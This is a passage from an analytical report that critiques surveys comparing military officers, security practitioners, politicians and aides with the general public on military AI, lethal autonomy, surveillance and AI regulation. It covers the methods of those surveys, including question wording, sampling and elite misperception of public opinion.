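In the researchers' model, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following the AI when it was wrong in the easier rounds, compared with 18.2% for the public. (The article also gives 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right.) Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

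Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education partly explains the difference between the cadets and the public, though they say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and so had more reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. ChatGPT was also released between the two surveys, so the cadets had had more opportunity to see AI make mistakes.

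The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. They say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with AI advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. They count 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which it agreed. A cadet who was already right had no reason to switch, and counting that as a rejection would greatly inflate the figure.

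In the experiment, cadets scored 0.61 on an index of trust in AI and the public scored 0.59, yet the public was about twice as likely to follow bad advice. In the statistical model, trust did not predict who followed it. If the same is true of colonels, Lushenko's ratings are a weak guide to how officers would treat an AI's recommendation.

In a much larger study with two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a more realistic tool, a replica of an AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of aversion to the system's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

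The Israeli result fits Lushenko's finding that civilian casualties lower trust more than anything else he varied. But reluctance to follow a machine is an error only if the machine is right. Refusing a recommended strike that would kill bystanders could be good judgement, and the abstract does not give the share of recommendations that should have been followed. Still, rejecting a machine that is right can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, under extreme stress, overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

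None of these experiments involved nuclear weapons. A commander deciding on a nuclear launch would have no earlier rounds to learn from, and an error would do far more harm, so rates from an aircraft quiz shouldn't be applied to nuclear command.

### Officers outside the United States

For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) surveyed officers at a similar career stage who were taking Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 respondents were 69% of those invited, a high response rate for an elite survey, and came from every branch of the armed forces and from the Border Guard. Most had served for ten to fifteen years.

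The officers strongly supported AI for demanding military tasks as long as humans stayed involved in decisions. One statement was that advanced AI could run precisely defined, limited operations by itself, including giving orders to soldiers. Many respondents objected that a human must remain responsible for lethal force. Some would let AI give orders to autonomous machines but not to people. Many said they could rely directly on an AI system's picture of the battlefield if the system had been thoroughly tested and they understood how it worked.

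Opinion seems to have moved between the two courses. By autumn 2025, officers rejected restricting AI to routine data collection and monitoring in most answers, and officers wrote that such limits would only give the adversary an advantage. Different people attended each course, and Russia's war in Ukraine had gone on for two more years by the second, which matters a great deal to officers in a country that borders Russia.

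Officers answering the questionnaire had to assume that the law allowed each proposal and that other NATO members had approved something similar. These assumptions isolate military judgement from legal doubts, but they also make acceptance easier by removing two of the strongest reasons an officer might have for saying no. The results are therefore not evidence of support for systems whose legality is in dispute.

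A smaller Finnish survey had a similar result on usefulness. In Mononen and Pulkka's *Perceptions of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, 21st-Century skills, and Their Learning Methods*, 48 staff-course officers and seven research staff rated AI the most useful of the emerging technologies on NATO's list. Lushenko also cites work by Miron and colleagues on senior British officers, who weighed largely the same factors as the American officers in his study. Turunen and Keinonen compare their findings with a 2019 study of Australian cadets, who also wanted humans involved in decisions. The studies used different questions, so they support a shared preference for human involvement but can't be used to rank countries.

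### Analysts and scholars

Foreign-policy professionals outside the armed forces may share some of these preferences. Lushenko writes that earlier research, including work by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, found that both security analysts and ordinary citizens preferred non-lethal uses of AI.

The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, polls scholars of international relations. These scholars can judge whether autonomous weapons would make wars more likely or treaties harder to verify, and they may advise governments on both. But they don't have to decide whether to fire on an AI system's advice, so their answers can't replace those of officers. A pollster could compare the two groups by giving both the same conjoint profiles to see whether they weigh civilian casualties, precision and regulation differently.

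### What a military classroom leaves out

War colleges and academies give researchers access to officers at two points in their careers. In November 2023, Lushenko repeated the conjoint survey with nearly 500 cadets training at American universities to become officers. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less precise systems, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission. Neither group includes many of the captains and sergeants who would operate the systems. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces.

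Lushenko's 800 ratings come from fewer than 100 officers. Having many ratings helps him compare AI systems, but collecting more from each officer would not correct any bias in who replied. These studies also focus on the Army, since his conjoint scenario concerned Army forces and West Point trains Army officers. Submarine commanders and fighter pilots, who have relied on automated systems for years, might answer differently.

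Recruitment through a course also affects who replies. At West Point, the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 44.6% completed the survey. The compulsory course was a good choice because it reached cadets in every subject. But students may be more careful than usual when someone who runs their course asks them to take a survey. The cadets also know that the academy teaches responsible use of AI, so some may have given the answer they learned in class.

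The conditions of command are the hardest thing for a survey to reproduce. An officer filling in a form is rested, faces no enemy and will not be blamed for the result. Military exercises come closer, because officers work in teams, under time pressure and with superiors watching. Researchers could insert a few wrong AI recommendations at random in an exercise and record which officers notice them, which follow them and which overrule the system when it is right. Asking the same officers beforehand how much they trust the system would show whether survey answers predict any of this behavior.

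## Comparing elite and public opinion

The West Point researchers compared cadets with members of the public who had done the same aircraft task three years earlier. Most claims about an elite–public gap on AI rest on weaker evidence, usually two polls with different questions. The gap is the difference between how an elite group and the general public answer the same question, so polls with different questions can't measure it, even with large samples.

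### Four conditions for a fair comparison

The difference between two published percentages has several possible sources:

published gap = real difference in opinion + effect of wording and options + change over time + errors in the two samples

To isolate the real difference between elite and public opinion, a pollster should ask both groups the same question, with the same answer options, in the same month, and document how each sample was recruited.

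Answer options can change a survey's results even when the question is identical. In one American poll from March 2026, 73% wanted a human to approve lethal force and about 15% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises the 73% to 85%. An elite survey without a "not sure" option could therefore show support 12 points higher than this poll even if elites and the public held the same views.

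Survey dates matter because opinion on AI has moved quickly. Support for government regulation rose by 18 points in about 13 months among the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed. They also note that concern about risk seems to have grown in the few public surveys that asked the same questions more than once. News can shift answers even faster. The survey by the Institute for Security and Technology closed a day before the Hugging Face breach became public, so comparing it with a public poll from August 2026 would mean comparing practitioners who had not heard of the breach with adults who had.

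The small size of the elite sample usually limits the precision of the comparison. If 108 MPs and 2,000 adults answered the same question, and both were random samples, the gap would have to be about 10 points to be statistically significant. Surveying 20,000 adults would barely lower that threshold. With 500 local officials and 2,000 adults, it would be about 5 points. Sponsors should therefore spend any extra money on surveying more politicians.

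### Who should approve a killing

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards on AI, commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 2,200 US adults on 6–8 March 2026. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73% thought military policy should require a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can kill a target. Among the security practitioners, 56% would propose a red line against lethal autonomy without human authorisation. These figures suggest that support for human control is 17 points higher among the public than among people who work on national security.

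Morning Consult asked the same adults about human control in several ways. The table gives shares calculated from the published counts.

| Question to the public | For human control | Against | Points above the practitioners' 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should decisions about lethal force involve meaningful human judgement? | 76% | 11% | 20 |
| Should policy require a human operator's approval before an AI system can kill? | 73% | 13% | 17 |
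| Do you support requiring a human operator's approval before an AI system can take a life? | 72% | 13% | 16 |
| Should the military have safeguards against AI mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons? | 66% | 18% | 10 |
| Should AI weapons ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life? | 57% | 29% | 1 |

The second and third questions are nearly the same, and their results differ by less than a point. The last question reverses the wording, so respondents had to disagree to favour human control. Support for human control was 16 points lower on that question than on the second. Wording alone could therefore explain 16 of the 17 points.

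One possible explanation for that drop is that some adults want human approval as a general rule but accept exceptions, such as a system that shoots down incoming missiles. The word "ever" would make them think of those exceptions, and the term "red line" might too. If so, 57% is the better figure to compare with the practitioners' 56%, and the gap shrinks to one percentage point.

The other explanation is that some people agree with any statement in a poll. If 57% always want human control, 13% never do, about 15% are unsure and the other 16% agree with both statements regardless of their views, the poll would produce both results. In that case, neither 73% nor 57% measures what the public thinks. At least 4% of respondents agreed both that lethal decisions should involve human judgement and that AI weapons should sometimes decide alone, which is consistent with either explanation. A follow-up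 question about specific exceptions would help show which explanation is right.

The practitioners' question also had a different format. They apparently picked red lines from a list, and people tend to tick fewer items on a list than they would approve one at a time. This could easily add several points to the gap, though nobody has measured the effect for this survey. The policies themselves are similar, since requiring human approval and banning killing without human authorisation would rule out much the same weapons.

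Both sponsors, ARI and the Future of Life Institute (which supported the practitioner survey), want stronger safeguards. If this influenced the questions, it probably pushed both results in the same direction, so part of the effect would cancel out in the comparison. The order of ARI's questions could still have affected its results. The first item on its list states that lethal decisions should not be "left entirely" to AI, which may have raised support for human approval soon afterward if respondents saw the items in that order.

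The practitioners' result comes from 111 of the 350 people invited. Support among all 350 would reach 73% only if about 81% of the other 239 favoured the red line. That is unlikely, because the institute's networks probably drew in the more cautious practitioners. A better sample of practitioners might well have put support below 56% and widened the gap.

The practitioner survey opened almost eight weeks after ARI's public poll and stayed open until mid-July. The poll followed the collapse of contract talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. ARI asked what the government should do if an AI company refuses to allow those two uses. The largest group (41%) wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards, and 31% weren't sure. Because of the dispute, people may have been thinking more about human control in March than they were by July.

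Together, these differences could explain the entire 17-point gap. But the effects of wording and sampling may also work in opposite directions and hide a real difference in opinion, so the comparison is too weak to show whether practitioners and the public agree.

The same two surveys can also be compared on surveillance. Among the practitioners, 52% would propose a red line against AI in mass surveillance. In the ARI poll, 62% of adults said the government should not be allowed to use AI to continuously track and analyse Americans' communications and movements, and 57% supported limits on government AI surveillance. The gap is 10 or 5 points, depending on the question. The public questions were about the US government and Americans' privacy or rights, whereas the red line as published covers all mass surveillance. An intelligence official who opposes spying on Americans but wants AI to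 sift foreign communications would have had to reject the red line.

### If a rival builds the weapons first

Public opinion on autonomous weapons also depends on what other countries do. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% of Americans opposed the US developing such weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked people to imagine that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, and that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. Axios' headline names China, but Gallup's own account mentions only "other nations".

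If the same people answered both questions, about a third of the opponents dropped their opposition. Asking the second question straight after the first may have encouraged them to change their minds, since being asked again can seem to imply that the answer should change. Giving each version to a random half of the sample would avoid this.

The published results of the practitioner survey include no red line with this condition, so the 56% support doesn't show what practitioners would want if China or Russia fielded autonomous weapons first. If support for the red line fell by as much as opposition did in the Gallup poll, it would drop to 40%. But practitioners may already have had rivals in mind. In their written answers, some stressed winning the competition, while others wanted to redirect resources towards arms control. The question about arms-control agreements, which 61% supported,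 comes closest to the reverse condition, in which rivals also accept limits.

Lushenko told war-college officers that another country had adopted a technology, but he measured their trust in it, not their support for developing it. His results therefore can't show whether officers' support is steadier than the public's.

Another survey found the public more permissive. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including 1,000 Americans, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, report that the fully autonomous use of lethal force was the least popular use in every country. Yet only in the United Kingdom did its average rating, 3.89, fall below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. (The article gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, which is an error.) The average American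 rating was therefore neutral or higher. Two months later, 57% of respondents told ARI's pollster that AI weapons should never decide alone.

The difference probably comes from the example Ipsos described, an AI-controlled "defense system" that automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield. This sounds more acceptable than a weapon that decides when to take a human life, and Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that an offensive weapon would probably have met more principled opposition. They also found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Some may think their own army needs a technology because it is dangerous. A poll showing that the public worries more about AI than an elite group does is therefore not evidence that the public wants tighter limits on military AI.

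How practitioners compare with the public depends on which public polling figure is used, so a writer can choose one to get a particular result. Practitioners look 20 points less restrictive than the public against ARI's question on human judgement. They look 8 points more restrictive against Gallup's 48%, and 24 points more restrictive against the 32% who still objected after a rival had built the weapons.

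### Identical questions to two groups

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compares how 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters rated the same 18 possible harms over three weeks in October 2023. The harms ranged from biased decisions and job losses to a terrorist attack, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Respondents used one slider to rate how likely each harm was in the next decade or two, from 0% to 100%, and another to rate how much it would affect society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

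Separating likelihood from impact makes disagreements easier to interpret, since two people may be equally worried about a cyberattack, one because it seems likely and the other because it would be devastating. Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and the difference was larger for impact. They also rated existential harms, which include extinction, as more likely than experts did. The two groups largely agreed on the order of the risks, and both saw existential harms as less likely than economic or ethical ones but far more damaging.

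On policy, voters were more likely than experts to want AI progress slowed. More than half of each group wanted international bodies, treaties and non-governmental organisations to manage most of the risks, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts preferred to leave this to the companies. Voters were also more wary of national governments than experts were.

This study meets the conditions on wording, options and date, but its samples are weaker. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and 1.5% agreed to take part. The email's subject line mentioned "Societal-Scale AI Risks", while the advertisement to voters mentioned only "Societal Issues", so interest in AI risk could have affected which experts replied but not which voters did. The researchers admit that the experts who replied may have been unusually concerned or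 unconcerned.

Four voters failed the attention checks, and weighting the other 396 to match the electorate reduced the sample's precision to that of about 141 unweighted respondents. The margin of error for a result near 50% is therefore about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for an unweighted sample of 396.

Even a perfect version of this study would not show whether policymakers differ from the public, because its experts were machine-learning researchers. They came from around the world, their average age was 32, and about 84% of those who finished the survey were men. Using the study as evidence about policymakers requires assuming that politicians think like these researchers. Most of the local officials surveyed did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption.

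The voters' wariness of national governments illustrates the problem. An obvious question is whether politicians share it, since it is partly about them, but machine-learning researchers can't answer for them.

A more recent paper, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), uses an interactive platform to compare the views of AI influencers with those of members of the US public. Influencers affect what people read and hear about AI, so they are closer to an elite than the average conference author is. But this influence doesn't give them authority over law, and policymakers who follow them may not share their hopes or fears.

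The 2026 surveys closest in date both polled specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey of forecasters run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, within the practitioners' survey period. Its topics include authoritarianism and the chance that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Institute staff also helped write the practitioner survey, so they are well placed to ask both groups the same question. If they recruited a public sample in the same weeks, they could compare forecasters, officials and ordinary adults at little extra cost.

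A pollster could strengthen the weak comparison on lethal force by asking practitioners and adults ARI's approval question in the same week, with "not sure" as an option for both. A random half of each group could get the version with "ever", and a separate random half could first read that a rival had already built such weapons. This would show whether knowing about a rival's weapons changes officials' answers as much as the public's. With only about 100 practitioners, though, the poll could detect only differences of 20 points or more.

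### Regulation

In a survey from May and June 2023 that covered no other elite group, 74% of American local officials agreed that government should regulate AI. Hatz and colleagues cite several polls in which most Americans also favoured regulation. This evidence can't show which group supported regulation more, because the polls used different questions and "most" could mean 55% or 85%.

In the October 2023 survey, voters had to choose who should manage the risks of AI and could not answer "nobody". If about 26% chose companies, the other 74% chose governments or international bodies. The same share of officials wanted regulation, but the match is a coincidence. Officials rated a single statement on a five-point scale and could choose the middle. Some of the 74% of voters may also have been thinking of the non-governmental organisations in the international option, which can't pass laws.

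**British MPs and the public.** In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, reports strong support for new laws:

- 87% would require developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.
- 75% would prohibit AI systems that can escape their environments.
- 63% would prohibit systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful.
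- 60% would outlaw the development of AI that is smarter than humans.

In YouGov's survey of MPs in May 2023, 60% put safety ahead of innovation. The same share of the public supported a ban, but an MP can put safety first without wanting to outlaw anything. The surveys were also 20 months apart, with a general election in between. A sponsor with a clear position wrote or approved the questions put to the public, and the published results include no question about trade-offs between a ban and cheaper medicines or economic growth.

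Perrigo's headline compares the public with the government, not with MPs. The Labour government had repeatedly delayed an AI bill, so its policy was clearly less strict than the rules most respondents supported. But a government can delay a bill that most MPs would vote for. To find out whether MPs differ from their voters, ControlAI could pay to include its own questions, word for word, in YouGov's next survey of MPs.

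In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult US citizens, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI, most Americans say* reports that nearly two-thirds, including majorities in both parties, thought government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Among senior congressional aides, 11% thought in April 2026 that a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ends.

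The gap of more than 50 points between 11% and two-thirds does not measure a difference of opinion, because the public judged what government had done, while the aides predicted what Congress would do.

In the undated Canvass, 63% of aides called legislation on AI risk important to their member. This result is not directly comparable with the Annenberg figure, though it looks like a better match, because the aides answered a different question on their member's behalf, probably about three years earlier. LSG could produce a valid comparison by asking aides for their own answer to Annenberg's question, with the same options.

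### Which public poll to use

Public polls sometimes give opposite results, so how elite and public opinion compare depends on which poll is used. Of the local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, 38% expected AI to help the national economy grow and 24% expected decline. According to Vigers and Lall, more Americans in spring 2025 expected AI to improve the economy than to worsen it. A year later, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the largest group in the Annenberg survey expected AI to harm the economy.

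Officials look about as hopeful as the public did in 2025 and more hopeful than the public did in 2026. Americans may have become more pessimistic between the two polls, or the polls may have worded the question differently. Neither explanation is evidence about officials, who were surveyed before both polls.

The table grades each comparison against the four conditions. "Weak" means the questions cover the same subject but differ in important ways, and "none" means the difference between the two figures has no useful meaning.

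| Issue | Elite figure | Public figure | Quality of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of lethal force, US | 56% of security practitioners back a red line (April–July 2026) | 57% to 76% for human control, depending on the question, in the ARI poll (March 2026) | Weak: different wording and options, and a convenience sample of practitioners |
| Autonomous weapons if a rival has them first, US | No published figure | 53% support development and 32% oppose it, according to Vigers and Lall (2025) | None: practitioners did not receive this condition in the published questions |
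| AI in mass surveillance, US | 52% of security practitioners back a red line (April–July 2026) | 62% would not let government track Americans this way, in the ARI poll (March 2026) | Weak: the red line is not limited to Americans |
| Government regulation of AI, US | 74% of local officials agree (May–June 2023) | A majority in several polls cited by Hatz and colleagues | Weak: same direction, but the size of any gap is unknown |
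| AI safety laws, UK | 60% of MPs put safety before innovation (May 2023) | 87% want proof of safety before release, according to Perrigo (January 2025) | Weak: different questions, 20 months and an election apart |
| Federal action on AI, US | 11% of senior aides expect a framework to pass (April 2026) | Nearly two-thirds say government has done too little, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) | None: a forecast against a judgement |
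| AI and the national economy, US | 38% of local officials expect growth and 24% decline (2022 and 2023) | More positive than negative in 2025, the reverse in 2026 | Weak: the result depends on which public poll is used |
| Likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks | AI experts give lower ratings (October 2023) | Voters give higher ratings, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues (October 2023) | Good on wording, options and date, but the experts are not policymakers |

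## Why elites and the public differ, and what politicians think voters want

Even perfectly matched surveys of politicians and voters would show how far the two groups differ on AI, but not why. The usual explanations are politicians' backgrounds, knowledge and responsibilities, what their party tells them, and the people they meet. Each predicts a slightly different pattern of answers, so a survey designed in advance to test them can distinguish some of them.

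### Five explanations and their predictions

Politicians tend to be older, better educated and more often male than the people they represent. Among the local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues, men were more optimistic than women about several of AI's effects. If men in the general public are also more optimistic, a mostly male council will look less worried than its voters even if holding office doesn't change anyone's views. The link between education and officials' worries varied by topic, so demographic differences could make elites look more worried than the public on some questions and less worried on others.

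Politicians may also differ from voters because they know things that most voters don't. If so, well-informed voters should answer much as politicians do, and the gap should be widest on technical questions. Knowledge probably explains less of the gap on AI than on older subjects, since most of the local officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. It may explain more of the gap between the public and specialists, such as the national-security practitioners.

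Politicians and voters may differ because politicians have to answer for the consequences of a policy. A voter who tells a pollster that the police should not use facial recognition never has to defend that decision to a police chief. If this explains the gap, politicians and voters should agree on broad principles and disagree on measures with visible drawbacks. Data centres are a possible example. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has courted companies such as Amazon to build them, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 21% of respondents in Annenberg's national survey would support new ones in their area, while 49% would oppose them. A governor has to think about jobs and tax revenue, but he also hears from the companies, and that contact could explain the difference too.

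If contact with industry or campaigners shapes legislators' views, those who meet many lobbyists should differ from similar colleagues who meet few. The direction of the difference would depend on which lobbyists they meet, since a chip maker and a group like ControlAI want different laws. Simply comparing the two sets of legislators would not show whether the meetings changed their views, because lobbyists often seek out people who already agree with them.

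Party cues should make elites more divided than the public, at least at first, because politicians hear their leaders' positions sooner and have more reason to repeat them. The public does not seem very divided yet. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from a national survey that AI is not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Ohio's legislators, by contrast, split sharply over whether the federal government should regulate AI. The questions differed, so this is only weak evidence that party cues are at work. Stronger evidence would be a gap between politicians and voters that opened in one party just after its leader took a position.

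### How much of a gap is composition?

The easiest explanation to test is that elites and the public differ demographically. The pollster reweights the public sample to match the elite's demographics and sees how much of the gap remains. In this invented example, education is the only characteristic that matters.

| Group | Support for an AI law among the public | Share of the public | Share of the elite |
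|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 57% | 35% | 75% |
| Everyone else | 77% | 65% | 25% |

Public support is 0.35 × 57 + 0.65 × 77, or 70%. With the elite's mix of education it would be 0.75 × 57 + 0.25 × 77, or 62%. If 58% of the elite support the law, the gap divides as follows:

total gap (70 − 58 = 12) = composition (70 − 62 = 8) + everything else (62 − 58 = 4)

Two-thirds of the gap would exist even if politicians held the same views as voters with the same education. The other 4 points could come from responsibility, party cues, contact or anything else the pollster did not measure. They could also be due to chance, because even a survey of 500 officials could not reliably detect a gap that small.

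The share of the gap that composition explains also depends on which group the pollster reweights. Suppose support within the elite is 55% among graduates and 67% among everyone else, which gives the same 58% overall. Reweighting the elite to match the public raises its support to about 63%, so composition now explains only 5 of the 12 points. Both calculations are correct. Reweighting the public estimates what voters would say if they resembled politicians, while reweighting the elite estimates what politicians would say if they resembled voters. The second estimate is more useful for judging whether a different set of candidates would vote differently on AI.

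Reweighting by education also removes some of the effect of knowledge, because people learn things at university, so a large composition effect doesn't rule out knowledge as the underlying reason. The method needs enough members of the public who resemble the elite. A poll of 2,000 adults may include only a few dozen men over 60 with postgraduate degrees, and their answers would count heavily after reweighting. No known study has applied the method to politicians' views on AI.

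### Kertzer's reassessment

In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer argued that researchers had exaggerated the differences between elites and the public. Part of his evidence came from American foreign policy surveys between 1975 and 2018, which asked 5,741 leaders and 20,479 members of the public matching questions. Before he adjusted for demographics, the correlation between elite and public answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. Afterward, it was at least 0.76 in every wave. These figures come from *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022).

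The increase suggests that the makeup of the two groups explains much of their difference on foreign policy. But the correlation only measures how similarly the groups rank policies. It would be a perfect 1 even if elites supported every policy 15 points less than the public did.

Kertzer also gathered 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on elites and on ordinary people. The studies tested 162 treatments, such as a change in the facts of a scenario. The two groups' reactions differed significantly for 39 of them (24%), or for 19 (12%) after a correction for the number of tests.

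Guntermann and Lenz object that most of the treatments may not have affected anyone. A treatment that affects neither elites nor the public provides little evidence about whether the two groups respond alike. They removed 23 treatments that were not real tests, such as placebos, and pooled similar ones, which left 90. Only 28 of these clearly affected the public, and only 30 clearly affected elites. (They describe these as shares of 139 or 162 treatments, but their charts suggest the base was 90.) In 63% of the cases where a treatment clearly affected elites, its effect on the public was significantly different.

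That 63% is probably too high. Treatments selected for their significant effects tend to be ones whose effects were exaggerated by chance, especially in small elite samples. Guntermann and Lenz say there are too few cases for a firm conclusion. They support Kertzer's other claim, because elites and the public gave similar answers without any treatment, with a correlation of 0.87 across a range of topics. So it is reasonable to expect modest gaps on AI until someone measures a large one, but less safe to assume that a warning about AI would move legislators as much as it moves voters.

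### State politicians misread their districts

Politicians who want to follow public opinion can misjudge it. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, asked American state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies. About 1,800 replied in October 2014, a response rate of 20.8%. To reduce the risk of staff answering, a screening question ended the online survey for anyone who was not the candidate. The researchers compared the estimates with a survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost identical wording. The last two columns of the table below give the average error in percentage points.

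| Policy | Actual support | Politicians' estimate | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −13 | −26 |
| Legal same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% | −2 | −15 |
| Abortion always a matter of choice | 55% | 46% | −6 | −15 |
| Legal status for some illegal immigrants | 46% | 37% | −6 | −13 |
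| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44% | 47% | −3 | +13 |
| Police may question suspected illegal immigrants | 38% | 50% | +8 | +18 |

The first five policies are liberal and the last two conservative, so politicians overestimated conservatism on all seven. Democrats did so on every policy except birth control. Politicians in more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, but the estimates were still too conservative almost everywhere. The pattern also held among incumbents, in competitive districts and when the researchers counted only people who had voted.

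Flaws in the public survey could not explain the difference between the parties. In districts where both candidates replied, Democrats underestimated support for the birth-control exemptions by about 4 points and Republicans overestimated it by 14. Both were estimating the views of the same voters, so at least one party's estimates were wrong even if the survey was flawed.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group of citizens. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House. The difference was 41% in districts with a Republican member but only 9% in those with a Democrat. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact officials, which could explain why politicians' errors on guns were so large. This evidence is indirect because it concerns Congress, while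 the politicians in the study held or were running for seats in state legislatures.

The same process could mislead an office about its constituents' views on AI. Suppose 70% of a district favours a licensing law for AI developers, but opponents are three times as likely to write in. The office would receive 90 letters against the law for every 70 in favour, so 56% of its mail would oppose it.

### Aides and the groups they hear from

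Congressional aides see constituents' mail before the member does. In follow-up interviews, aides told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that offices log calls, emails and letters in a database, and that the tallies often inform advice on how to vote. More than 80% of the senior aides in the 2016 survey said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice. But they estimated those opinions poorly. Support for background checks ranged from 73% to 95% across districts and states, and 91% of aides underestimated it in their own. Similarly, 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions.

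Every Democratic aide underestimated constituents' support for repealing Barack Obama's health-care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. On all five policies in the survey, aides who supported the policy estimated public support 17 to 36 points higher than aides who opposed it. Years of experience in Congress made no difference.

Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups made larger errors. This is only a correlation, and nearly all the business groups in the study were also conservative, so the effects of money and ideology are hard to separate. An experiment that randomly varied who sent aides hypothetical letters about a bill offers better evidence. Aides were more likely to consider the letters representative of their constituents if they came from businesses rather than ordinary citizens.

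The list experiment is much weaker evidence. It estimated that 45% of aides had been influenced by a group that gave money to their member's campaign, but the margin of error is about 53 points, so the true share could be zero. The statement about influence was also mild, since it only required the aide to have developed "a new perspective" on a policy after speaking with such a group.

### Later studies find other errors

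More recent research also finds that elites misjudge the public, but differs on the direction. In the Niskanen Center interview *Elites misperceive the public*, the researcher Alexander Furnas discusses a study in which people on all sides overestimated how much the public agreed with them. Such projection would lead liberals to think the public is more liberal than it is. Society Today's *Egocentrism in politics*, which appears to summarise the same study, gives an average error of 13.7 points among unelected officials.

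*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that foreign-policy elites made a different error, believing the American public was more isolationist than it was. The study compared 4,852 elites with 13,687 members of the public on 24 questions between 2004 and 2024. In the journal version, Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) attribute the error mainly to stereotypes about ordinary Americans rather than to projection.

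These results don't necessarily contradict Broockman and Skovron, who expected the conservative bias to shrink or reverse if other groups became more active. They found no sign of this bias in earlier decades, when Republicans and Democrats contacted politicians at more similar rates. *Understanding and reducing biases in elite beliefs about the electorate* considers both unequal exposure to voters and politicians' own opinions as causes. Encouraging officials not to project their views onto voters reduced their tendency to overstate support for policies they favoured, but made them no better at identifying what the majority wanted.

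### Nobody has asked about AI

No known study has asked officials to estimate public opinion on AI, or shown them polls on AI and measured the effect, so applying this research to AI is an inference. Projection probably occurs on AI too, because it has appeared on many subjects. If so, a legislator who thinks extinction from AI is science fiction will tend to believe that voters agree. The conservative bias is a poor guide to how politicians misjudge opinion on AI, since AI regulation does not yet divide the public clearly into left and right. Their errors could well be larger than on guns or abortion, where opinion is fairly stable and they have had decades to learn it.

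Such a study would need to use the same question wording for officials and the public. In ARI's poll, 57% of Americans wanted a human to approve lethal force on one question and 76% on another, so an official who guessed 60% would be 3 points too high or 16 points too low. Researchers could borrow questions from AI SHARE, a Purdue University database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, described in Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. They would need fresh public answers to the questions they chose.

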